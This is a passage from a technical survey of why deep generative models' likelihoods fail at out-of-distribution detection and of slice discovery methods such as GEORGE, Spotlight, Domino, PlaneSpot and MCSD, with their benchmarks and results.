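Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to simple statistics. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but pixel values in the house-number images (SVHN) vary less around the average. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the log density falls away from a central peak, images closer to the centre score higher on average. The derivation is a rough approximation and covers only flows that stretch space equally for every image, but those flows did show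 the effect in experiments.

### Four explanations

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that the house numbers lie in a region of high density outside the typical set, like the origin of the Gaussian. This is consistent with the fact that samples drawn from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Their test computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images and flags the batch if the average is too far from the training average in either direction. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ordinary images. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. The test also flagged 1% to 2% of ordinary batches.

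| Flow trained on | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The results with large batches are impressive, but a team choosing images for inspection has to rank them one at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that batches drawn entirely from one source are unrealistic in most applications. The test also fails when two datasets have the same likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalized the test, found that it worked well on the usual benchmarks, and concluded that the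 earlier failures do not by themselves prove that the models' densities are wrong.

A newer score of this kind uses the length of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image. For the standard Gaussian, this length equals the radius, so it is 0 at the origin and about 31.6 for samples. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that the score outperforms others on various benchmarks, despite criticism of the typical-set idea.

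Kirichenko and colleagues blame the architecture instead. Many flows consist of coupling layers, which hide some of the pixels and transform them using the rest. If a layer predicts the hidden pixels accurately, it can magnify the small remaining errors, which raises the likelihood, so training favours accurate prediction. A pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours, since adjacent pixels usually have similar colours. This works on almost any structured image, whatever it shows. When a flow trained only on clothing received a handwritten digit, its layers predicted the hidden pixels well.

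Hiding half the image at a time did not prevent this. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly from the top, but it encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the next layer used to reconstruct the top. Narrowing the small networks inside the layers limited such shortcuts and improved OOD detection. A flow explicitly trained to tell two datasets apart could do so, so it had the capacity, but ordinary training didn't lead it to use that capacity. Coupling layers can't be the whole cause, since PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders don't have them and fail too. Reliance on local pixel patterns may explain the failures in all these models, because it isn't specific to one architecture.

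Another explanation is that simple images are easy to predict and so get high likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as especially common when the new data are "simpler" than the training set. One remedy is to correct the likelihood for each image's complexity. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared several such remedies on a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows AUROC for the plain likelihood, the complexity correction, and a likelihood ratio, which divides the likelihood by that of a second model meant to capture only the background.

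| OOD images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.967 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Photographs of scenes | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.991 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The correction fixes the failure on digits, which supports the complexity explanation. But it does not improve detection of Japanese characters, and it reduces detection of noise and scenes, both complex, to about chance. Complexity therefore cannot be the only problem with the likelihood, and subtracting it discards information that was useful for detecting other outliers.

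Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to misestimation, meaning the models learned the wrong densities. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that this conclusion depends on assuming that ordinary images and outliers never overlap. If no image of a house number could come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, its true density there is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density must be wrong. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the assumption is fragile because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere.

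These explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. The architecture could cause a model to misestimate densities, and by assigning higher density to predictable pixels, it would favour simple images. Misestimation seems to explain the house-number case better, since nothing about photographs of animals and vehicles implies that their distribution has high density at images of house numbers. But the Gaussian example shows that even a perfectly estimated density would not be a safe measure of what is ordinary.

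### Better density models, worse detection

Misestimation is not the only problem, because a model that fits the data better can be worse at detecting outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports several cases in which better models did not detect outliers better. One used the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance, fitted to a ResNet-50's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. As the fitted covariance matrix was gradually replaced with the identity matrix, which ignores all differences in spread and all correlations, the model fit ordinary images steadily worse but detected new classes from ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

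Flows of different sizes were also trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and used to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit detected them poorly, but beyond a certain point, a better fit lowered the AUROC.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Ordinary data follow a bell curve centred at 0, outliers follow one centred at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The perfect density model is centred at 0, and ranking points by its density gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model centred very far to the left describes the data very badly, but its density ranks points by how far right they lie, which gives about 0.921. The perfect model does worse because it also flags ordinary points on the left, where there are few outliers. Nobody could choose the better outlier detector without knowing that the outliers lie to the right.

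Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. The paper tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, scoring images by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The loss detected species photographs as outliers reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The model often accurately reconstructed texture images that had noise added, although it had not trained on that dataset. The flow could similarly predict the pixels of digits.

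Reconstruction can still help when a model cannot reproduce the anomaly. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, generative models located the anomalies that had made a liver segmentation model fail on abdominal scans. Such a method marks the region that differs, so a person can see what to check. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing any deep density model with a plain Gaussian that has a full covariance matrix. A team can do this in minutes, and if the deep model ranks known anomalies no better than the Gaussian does, there is little reason to use it.

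### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density could still mislead with unlimited data and a perfect model. They hold that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself, so rewriting its measurements without losing information should not change the answer. A perfect classifier can still give the same answer, because the rewriting can be undone first, but the density changes because it is probability per unit of volume, and rewriting the measurements stretches some volumes and shrinks others.

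Suppose a feature $x$ follows an exponential distribution, with density $e^{-x}$ for positive values. The density is 0.905 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.0067 at $x = 5$, so the second input looks about 134 times as unusual. Now replace $x$ with $u = 1 - e^{-x}$, which is the share of the data with a smaller value of $x$. Each $x$ corresponds to exactly one $u$, so the change loses nothing. The density of $u$ is

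$$p_U(u) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{du}{dx}\right|^{-1} = \frac{e^{-x}}{e^{-x}} = 1$$

The two inputs are now at 0.095 and 0.993, and both have a density of 1. Converting a feature to percentiles removes every difference in density, so a density score can no longer rank the inputs. One might still call 0.993 extreme because it is close to the end of the scale, but that judgement is based on position rather than density.

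The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh extend it to show that, for nearly any ranking of inputs, some reversible change of coordinates makes the true density produce that ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting embeddings to a standard Gaussian, as flows do, therefore does not determine which individual inputs are unusual.

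Typicality depends on such choices too. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 has a radius of $\sqrt{1000}$, so its density is typical of samples. But the average of its coordinates is 1, while for samples this average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.032, which puts the point more than 31 standard deviations away. The origin has a typical average but a radius of 0, far below that of samples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses these two quantities to argue that any notion of typicality involves a subjective choice of what to measure.

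Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design such changes of coordinates to defeat a density score, but they point out that camera sensors, contrast processing and downsampling all transform images for reasons unrelated to finding anomalies. They also construct a picture made mostly of near-black pixels, with a few white ones that stand out to any viewer. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of values that their density equals that of the black ones, and a perfect density score flags only a certain dark grey. The argument shows that density cannot define an anomaly by itself, but experiments are needed to determine how well densities in a sensible feature space rank images.

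### Choosing a reference

The obvious reply is that some coordinates mean more than others. If $x$ is a distance in metres, and a metre matters equally everywhere on the scale, then density per metre is a reasonable measure and density per percentile is not. A more explicit version of the reply compares two densities:

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ describes how inputs would be distributed if they came from some other, specified source. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the exponential example, take a reference that is uniform from 0 to 10, with a density of 0.1. The ratios are 9.05 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.067 at $x = 5$. In terms of $u$, the density is 1 at both points, but the reference density has become 0.11 and 14.8, which gives the same two ratios.

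An ordinary density score is the special case of a density ratio in which the reference is uniform, so a team that uses one has implicitly chosen that reference. For road images, the reference could instead be a large collection of footage from many countries. An image that is common in that footage but rare in the training set would then rank as unusual, while an image that is rare in both might not.

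No reference suits every purpose. The likelihood ratio in the table above greatly improved digit detection but lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 0.998 to 0.546. More generally, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that without assumptions about which outliers matter, no method can guarantee better results than chance.

A well-chosen representation can help in a similar way, because it determines which differences between images affect the density. Kirichenko and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both found that generative models detected OOD images better with high-level features than with pixels. The features must also have a sensible scale, because Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies even to a representation that contains only relevant information.

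A team can check all these choices against the tested model's own mistakes. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. The errors included mistakes on ordinary test images as well as on attacked and OOD ones. To check its own pool, a team can label a few images that one setting ranks as unusual and another as ordinary, then see whether the model gets them wrong. If the road model handles new images of carts correctly, the setting that ranks them highest is wasting labels.

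## How slice discovery groups errors

Once a team has labelled enough of its pool, it can look for what the model's mistakes have in common. In the invented pool of road images, the outlier score missed 380 of the 500 failures. Suppose 150 of those come from a set of 600 pictures of wet roads at night. These pictures make up 6% of the pool, probably too many to look unusual, but the model fails on a quarter of them. Slice discovery methods try to put such pictures side by side, where a person would notice the pattern.

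### The problem and why it needs labels

In the formal version in *Domino*, a method receives a trained classifier and $n$ labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$. It returns slicing functions

$$\psi^{(j)}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

each of which decides whether a labelled image belongs to group $j$. A method succeeds on a true slice if, for one of its functions, more than a share $\beta$ of the images in the group belong to that slice. Ten pictures of wet roads at night would satisfy this condition, even though the slice has 600. Plumb and colleagues therefore also require the groups to cover enough of the slice, and they want the groups in order of importance, because people will start at the top.

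The group must also have a high error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) requires the group's average loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, to exceed the average over all the data by a set margin.

Coherence is harder to put into a formula because it depends on what people can describe, so the methods below use closeness in a feature space as a substitute.

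The training images already have the labels these methods need, but Yu and colleagues point out that a deep network usually fits them so well that its few mistakes there reveal little about its mistakes on new images. A team using these methods therefore needs a large, separate labelled set. At a failure rate of 5%, 300 random images contain about 15 failures, too few to divide into groups.

### GEORGE: cluster first, check errors afterwards

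*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect systematic errors to be visible in the model's features. Within one class, those features determine whether the model is right. If two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means the distributions differ.

The accuracy gap between two subclasses sets a minimum on how much their distributions differ. If a model is right on 97% of one subclass and 63% of another, the region where it answers correctly holds 97% of the first and 63% of the second. The two distributions must then differ by at least 34 percentage points, but they may still overlap by up to 66%, so the subclasses may not form distinct clusters.

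GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, reduces the activations of a model's second-to-last layer to a few dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, where models frequently do worst. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out spurious ones with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

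Slice discovery can expose errors among ordinary inputs, as in the case of a skin lesion classifier. The classifier's overall AUROC was 0.957, but about half the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. The AUROC fell to 0.922 without those images, and to 0.875 when the only benign images included were of lesions that had needed a biopsy. In 70% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images showed these biopsied benign lesions. They made up 23% of the benign images, so an outlier score would have been unlikely to flag them.

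The clusters were often much less pure. The table describes the cluster that best matched each hidden subclass. The bird classifier separated land birds from water birds, and the face classifier separated blond people from everyone else.

| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
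| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, outside encoder | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Someone looking through the cluster that contained most of the blond men would see about six women for every man, and could easily miss the pattern. The mixture also makes the problem look less severe, since the classifier was right on 56.7% of its worst cluster but only 40.3% of blond men. Replacing the model's features with features from an encoder pretrained on a large image collection made the cluster much purer. But on the other datasets GEORGE did better with the model's own features, so choosing a feature space is as difficult here as for outlier scores.

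GEORGE also retrains the model to reduce the loss on its worst cluster. This raised accuracy on blond men to 53.7%, and accuracy on the worst group of birds from 63.3% to 76.2%. Even an impure cluster can therefore help repair a model, although it may not help a person understand the failure.

### Spotlight: search for a region of high loss

GEORGE doesn't use errors to form its clusters, and it can't group images from different classes. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for errors directly, across all classes at once. Their program places a sphere in the feature space and gives each image a weight

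$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at the edge. The number $\tau$ controls the sphere's size. The program adjusts both to maximize the weighted average loss:

$$\max_{\mu, \tau} \ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Without the minimum weight $S$, the best sphere would contain only the image with the highest loss. The search begins with a sphere around the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find another group, the program lowers the loss of each image in proportion to its weight in the first sphere and searches again.

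d'Eon and colleagues tried values of $S$ from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spheres showed no common theme and the largest took in too much, so they settled on 2% for images. In a set of 10,000 images, that is a total weight of 200. A slice of 50 images can't supply it, so the sphere has to include neighbours on which the model may do well.

For a model that predicts gender from faces, the first five spheres contained mostly faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, respectively. The program had no labels for age, race or camera angle. By contrast, the images with the highest losses were a mix of blurred, dark and badly framed faces, and the images in each of GEORGE's clusters had little in common besides their label.

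On ImageNet, the spheres contained groups such as people at work, tools, and green plants with an animal hidden among them. Some of these groups seem to reflect problems with the labels. When a photograph shows a person using a tool, the single correct label could be the person, the task or the tool. A list of high-loss groups doesn't show whether the loss comes from a weakness in the model or from ambiguous labels.

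d'Eon and colleagues judged coherence by looking at the images themselves, and they describe their results on chest X-rays as more ambiguous.

### Domino: model the errors and the embedding together

Spotlight sees only the loss, so it can mix cats called dogs with dogs called cats. *Domino* models the true class and the predicted class separately. Its method first embeds the images with CLIP, or with a similar encoder trained on medical images and reports. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of several clusters. In cluster $j$, embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, and true and predicted classes each have their own probabilities. The program chooses all of these to maximize

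$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} \pi_j \, f_j(z_i) \left( p^{(j)}_{y_i} \, \hat p^{(j)}_{\hat y_i} \right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of the data in cluster $j$. The density $f_j(z_i)$ is high when the embedding $z_i$ is close to the cluster's centre. The two factors in brackets are high when the true class $y_i$ and the predicted class $\hat y_i$ are common in the cluster. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the classes count relative to the embedding.

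Because the model describes all the data, it also finds clusters on which the classifier does well. The program therefore fits 25 clusters and returns those with the largest difference between predicted and true classes:

$$\sum_{c} \left| \hat p_c^{(j)} - p_c^{(j)} \right|$$

where $p_c^{(j)}$ and $\hat p_c^{(j)}$ are the shares of class $c$ among the true and predicted classes. This measure can miss a bad cluster. If a cluster holds 50 cats called dogs and 50 dogs called cats, half its images are cats by either count, and the difference is 0 although every prediction is wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each cluster with images that nearly all have the same true class and the same predicted class.

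The last step names the slices. CLIP places text and images in the same space, so the program can compare a slice with a list of phrases. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the most common class there, and picks the phrase whose embedding $t$ has the largest dot product with the result:

$$\arg\max_{t}\ t^\top \left( \bar z_{\text{slice}} - \bar z_{\text{class}} \right)$$

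Without the subtraction, the nearest phrase for a slice of cars in snow would probably be "car". The subtraction removes much of what all the cars share, which makes "snow" a more likely match. For ImageNet, the phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The program always returns a best match, so a slice gets a name even when its shared attribute is missing from the list.

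### When the weight on errors is too high

A small example shows what $\gamma$ does. A dataset has 1,000 labelled images of cars, 100 taken at night and 900 during the day. The model misclassifies 30 of the night images and 45 of the day images as trucks, so its error rate is 30% at night and 5% during the day. In a one-dimensional embedding, the night images are centred on 0 and the day images on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1.

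Suppose the program can form only two clusters. It could split the images by time of day or by whether the model is right. The table gives Domino's objective for each split (higher is better).

| Clusters | Worse cluster | Its error rate | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and day | 100 night images | 30% | −1,984 | −4,142 |
| Wrong and right | 30 night and 45 day images | 100% | −2,352 | −2,352 |

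With $\gamma = 1$, dividing by time of day scores higher. The worse cluster is coherent, and its error rate measures how the model performs at night. With $\gamma = 10$, dividing by correctness scores higher, and the worse cluster contains all 75 mistakes, most of them from the day. This division fits the predictions perfectly despite fitting the embeddings badly, and the exponent multiplies that advantage. The higher-scoring division changes at a $\gamma$ of about 2.5.

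Domino's own setting is 10, but this example exaggerates its effect because Domino's embeddings usually have many more dimensions, often 128, and each dimension adds to the embedding's influence. With 25 clusters, the program can also separate nighttime mistakes from daytime ones.

That separation makes the groups coherent again but makes their error rates misleading. A cluster that holds only the 30 mistakes made at night suggests that the model always fails at night, although it is right on 70% of night images. Plumb and colleagues give the same warning about a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the misclassified 10%, the model's accuracy appears to be zero. A team should therefore measure the error rate on new images that fit the group's description, not on the returned group.

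*Domino* advises lowering $\gamma$ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model performs well on them. A person therefore has to judge the slices' coherence to tune a method meant to find coherent slices.

### PlaneSpot: cluster in two dimensions

Another way to include errors is to add the loss to the embedding as one more coordinate before clustering. *Domino* reports that this often fails, probably because the loss has little effect on the clusters when there are hundreds of other coordinates. PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, avoids this problem by first reducing the embedding to two dimensions.

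The program processes one class at a time. It reduces the tested model's activations to two coordinates with scvis, a technique that biologists developed to identify cell types, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight $w$. If an image lies at (0.3, 0.7) on the map and the model gives its true class a probability of 0.2, its coordinates are $(0.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.2w)$. With $w = 0$, confidence has no influence on the clusters. With a very large $w$, each cluster contains images of similar confidence from all over the map, so the clusters lose coherence, as they do with a large $\gamma$.

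A Gaussian mixture divides these points into clusters. The program picks the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but charges for every extra parameter. It ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors:

| Cluster | Errors | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 images | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| 20 images | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 images | 3 | 100% | 3 |

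*CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent their wrong predictions are and how tightly their members cluster, and it penalises very small slices. Ranking by error rate alone could put a slice of three images first, while ranking by number of errors alone would favour large clusters with ordinary error rates.

PlaneSpot did well against earlier methods in Plumb and colleagues' own tests, but its clusters also have a fixed kind of shape. When they examined two-dimensional maps of large image collections, several known systematic errors were separated from the other images, but many of these errors formed small clusters or unusual shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably not return.

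### Manifold compactness: follow the neighbours

In a Gaussian cluster, images become less typical in every direction away from the centre. Photographs of the same car from all sides might instead form a ring. A Gaussian wide enough to cover the ring would also cover its middle, where the images may be quite different.

Yu and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a network of neighbours. They embed the labelled images with CLIP and link each one to its $k$ nearest neighbours, setting $q_{ij} = 1$ if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $\hat S$ is

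$$\text{MC}(\hat S) = \frac{1}{|\hat S|} \sum_{i, j \in \hat S} q_{ij}$$

This is the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. A ring-shaped slice can score highly, because only neighbouring images need to be close together.

Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximizes loss and compactness together:

$$\max_{w} \ \sum_{i} w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

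The slice consists of the $\alpha n$ images with the largest weights. Suppose one place is left. An isolated mistake with a loss of 3 would add 3 to the total. A correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 and eight links to the slice would add $0.1 + 8\lambda$, so it gets the place if $\lambda$ is above about 0.36. As with $\gamma$ and $w$, someone has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how much coherence counts relative to loss.

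Yu and colleagues argue that compactness captures meaning better than variance does. On a collection of celebrity faces, variance was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2), although blond men are the narrower group. Compactness was always higher for the narrower group. But they measured compactness on random samples of 150 images, which favours small groups. Drawing 150 images from a group of 1,500 keeps about a tenth of each image's neighbours, while drawing them from 15,000 keeps about a hundredth, so the smaller group would score higher even if it were no more coherent.

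Yu and colleagues ran a more convincing test on 886 settings from *Domino*'s benchmark, in which the experimenters know which slice the model does badly on. On average, 47% to 61% of the ten images that MCSD ranked highest belonged to the known slice, depending on the type of slice. Domino, the best of the earlier methods, reached 36% to 53%.

They also ran MCSD on three larger datasets. The table compares the model's performance on the slice with its performance on all images of the same category. The figures are accuracy for faces and X-rays and average precision for the road images. Average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds.

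| Category | All images | MCSD's slice | What the sampled images shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4 | 33.8 | men |
| Healthy chest X-rays | 91.0 | 63.3 | left side view |
| Pedestrians | 71.4 | 53.8 | night |
| Traffic lights | 69.2 | 57.3 | night |

Spotlight found slices with even lower performance for blond people (26.3) and traffic lights (46.3), but they were less compact. MCSD optimizes compactness directly, so its higher compactness scores are not independent evidence of quality. The descriptions in the last column are based on small random samples of images, and Yu and colleagues knew which method had produced each slice.

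MCSD needs only a loss, so it also works for object detectors, which Domino and PlaneSpot cannot handle. It still groups whole images, even if the detector missed only one of several pedestrians. *GH-ESD* (2025) groups individual objects instead. It measures how well each object fits a description, because a strict cutoff between objects that fit and objects that don't makes error rates sensitive to noise.

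### Subtracting the class average

All these methods can end up with clusters that mainly reflect the classes. An encoder tends to emphasise the largest object in a picture, so photographs of poodles lie near other poodles, whether they show a beach or a sofa. Domino removes the class average only when it names a slice. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, subtract it before clustering:

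$$r_x = e_x - e_c$$

where $e_x$ is the image's embedding and $e_c$ is the average embedding of its class. If an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its surroundings, $r_x$ mostly describes the surroundings. The program reduces these differences to ten dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of any shape and leaves scattered points out. A generative model, GPT-5 mini, then looks at ten images from each cluster and describes their similarities in up to five words.

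The subtraction worked as intended on photographs of 93 dog breeds. The silhouette score of the breeds, treated as clusters, fell from 0.64 to −0.13, meaning that images no longer lay closest to their own breed. The method grouped 887 test images into nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying indoors on furniture.

The classifier was right on 90% of the images overall. Its accuracy was 94% on the snow cluster and 96% on a cluster of dogs on grass, but 71% on a cluster of blurred or low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds. That cluster had only 14 images, four of which were misclassified. At the overall error rate, 14 random images would contain four or more errors about 4% of the time. Since there were nine clusters, one such result is weak evidence of a systematic error.

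The method also left 53% of the images outside every cluster. The classifier was wrong on 9% of these images, so they contained roughly half of all its errors. A team that read only the cluster descriptions would have missed those errors.

Alblas and colleagues then damaged the test images with artificial snow, rain, motion blur or one of two kinds of black bar, which lowered accuracy to 38%. The method now assigned every image to one of three clusters. Snow and rain shared a cluster, blur shared one with images partly covered by a single black area, and nearly all images with several bars fell into the third. The strength of the damage did not affect the grouping. These patterns are much easier to group than most natural ones because each changes the picture in the same way every time.

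The subtraction works less well when a class nearly always appears in the same surroundings. Suppose a number in the embedding is 0 for land and 1 for water, and 95% of water birds appear on water. Their average is 0.95, so subtracting it leaves 0.05 for a water bird on water and −0.95 for one on land. The birds on land still stand out. But if every water bird in the set were on water, the subtraction would remove the water completely, and no cluster could reveal that background.

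A dataset of military vehicles came close to this case. Its 289 images were cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and subtracting the averages barely changed how the vehicle classes were arranged. The clusters largely matched the videos. The classifier was 44% accurate on one cluster, which consisted almost entirely of images from a single low-quality video. Its accuracy on that video was 45%. The generated description of the cluster listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" but did not mention the poor quality. The team could have found the same problem by computing the accuracy for each video.

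## Whether discovered slices are real failures

Slice discovery methods search for groups with high error rates, so the error rate of a group they return is weak evidence of the error rate on similar images outside it. In the example from Plumb and colleagues, a model that was right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people appeared to be wrong on all of them. Such a group is coherent, because every picture in it shows zebras with people. But if the model is also 90% accurate on the rest of the data, there is no systematic error, and a team that collects more such pictures to fix it would waste its effort.

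Running the method on new images would repeat this selection effect. Domino and PlaneSpot use the true label and the model's output to assign images to groups, so they would again tend to select the zebra pictures that the model gets wrong. A fair measure requires choosing images by the description alone.

Judging a whole method is harder, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's systematic errors. Plumb and colleagues point out that researchers cannot realistically test a model on every coherent subset of a photograph collection. Without the list, researchers can't tell what share of the errors a method missed, or whether a group that matches no known error is a false alarm or an error nobody knew about. Some researchers therefore train models to have errors that the researchers choose. Others ask people to describe the groups and then check whether the descriptions are right.

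### Planted slices in real datasets

*Domino* takes the planting approach with collections that already have detailed labels, such as ImageNet and the celebrity photographs of CelebA. The experimenters pick a task and an attribute, then alter the training data so that a model is likely to do badly on images with that attribute. They used three kinds of alteration, each modelled on failures in published studies:

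- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- In a correlation slice, an attribute tends to accompany the class, so the model learns to rely on it and fails where the two come apart. One real case is a collapsed lung without the chest drain that doctors use to treat it.
- In a noisy-label slice, 1% to 30% of the subclass has wrong labels.

The experimenters kept a setting only if the trained network's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. This left 1,235 settings, comprising 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. To score a method, they took the ten examples that belonged most strongly to each returned group and counted how many came from the planted slice. The precision-at-10 is the highest share achieved by any group.

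Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. *Domino* doesn't state how high the precision had to be for a slice to count as found.

The 36% may be too low, because a trained network also has systematic errors that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with simulated models, whose predictions they drew at random so that 40% were right inside the slice and 75% to 80% outside it. This left no other pattern to find. Scores were often higher, but the average precision-at-10 for photographs was still only 0.57, so unplanted errors cannot explain all the misses.

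Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings. For those in photographs, a much simpler method beat Domino. It groups images by their combination of true and predicted class. If a bird classifier has learned to rely on sky, for example, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky without birds, so collecting the false alarms is enough to expose the problem. A team should probably look through the false alarms and misses for each class before it tries any clustering.

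The experimenters also checked the names that Domino gives its slices. For photographs, its first choice among thousands of phrases was more often wrong than right. It was the planted attribute or a synonym in 35% of the rare settings, 41% of the correlation settings and 39% of the noisy-label settings. The right name was among the first ten in roughly half of all cases.

### SpotCheck and its photographic counterpart

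Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a framework that generates synthetic images, so that they would know every systematic error in their test. The images contain squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in features such as colour, size and stripes. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether an image contains a square. They planted each error by mislabelling every training image with a certain combination of features, for example orange striped squares next to text on a speckled background.

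They made 100 such datasets and models, each with one to three planted errors. Five to seven features defined each error. The networks were almost always wrong on images within the planted errors and about 99% accurate on the rest, so further systematic errors are unlikely.

Their scoring counts a returned group as belonging to a planted error if at least 80% of the group's images come from that error. It counts the error as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. Suppose an error covers 200 images, and a method returns one group of 100 images, 90 of them from the error, and another of 90 images, 80 of them from the error. Both groups belong to the error, and if they don't overlap, they contain 170 of its 200 images, or 85%, so the error counts as found. A third group of 60 images, with only 30 from the error, would be a false discovery. Combining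 groups is reasonable because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the problem is zebras.

The discovery rate is the share of planted errors that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of the groups it returns that don't belong to any planted error. The false discovery rates below leave out models on which a method found nothing, so they make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

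Plumb and colleagues then planted errors in the same way in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Some planted errors were broad ("zebras") and others specific ("elephants with people"). The experimenters dropped the 25 of 90 models that did not learn all the intended errors. They lowered both thresholds to 0.5 because photographs are harder. In a smaller test on animal photographs from another collection, OpenImages, each planted error was one kind of bird, and a method had to cover only 30% of it. The table includes Barlow, an earlier method that separates images with a decision tree.

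| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
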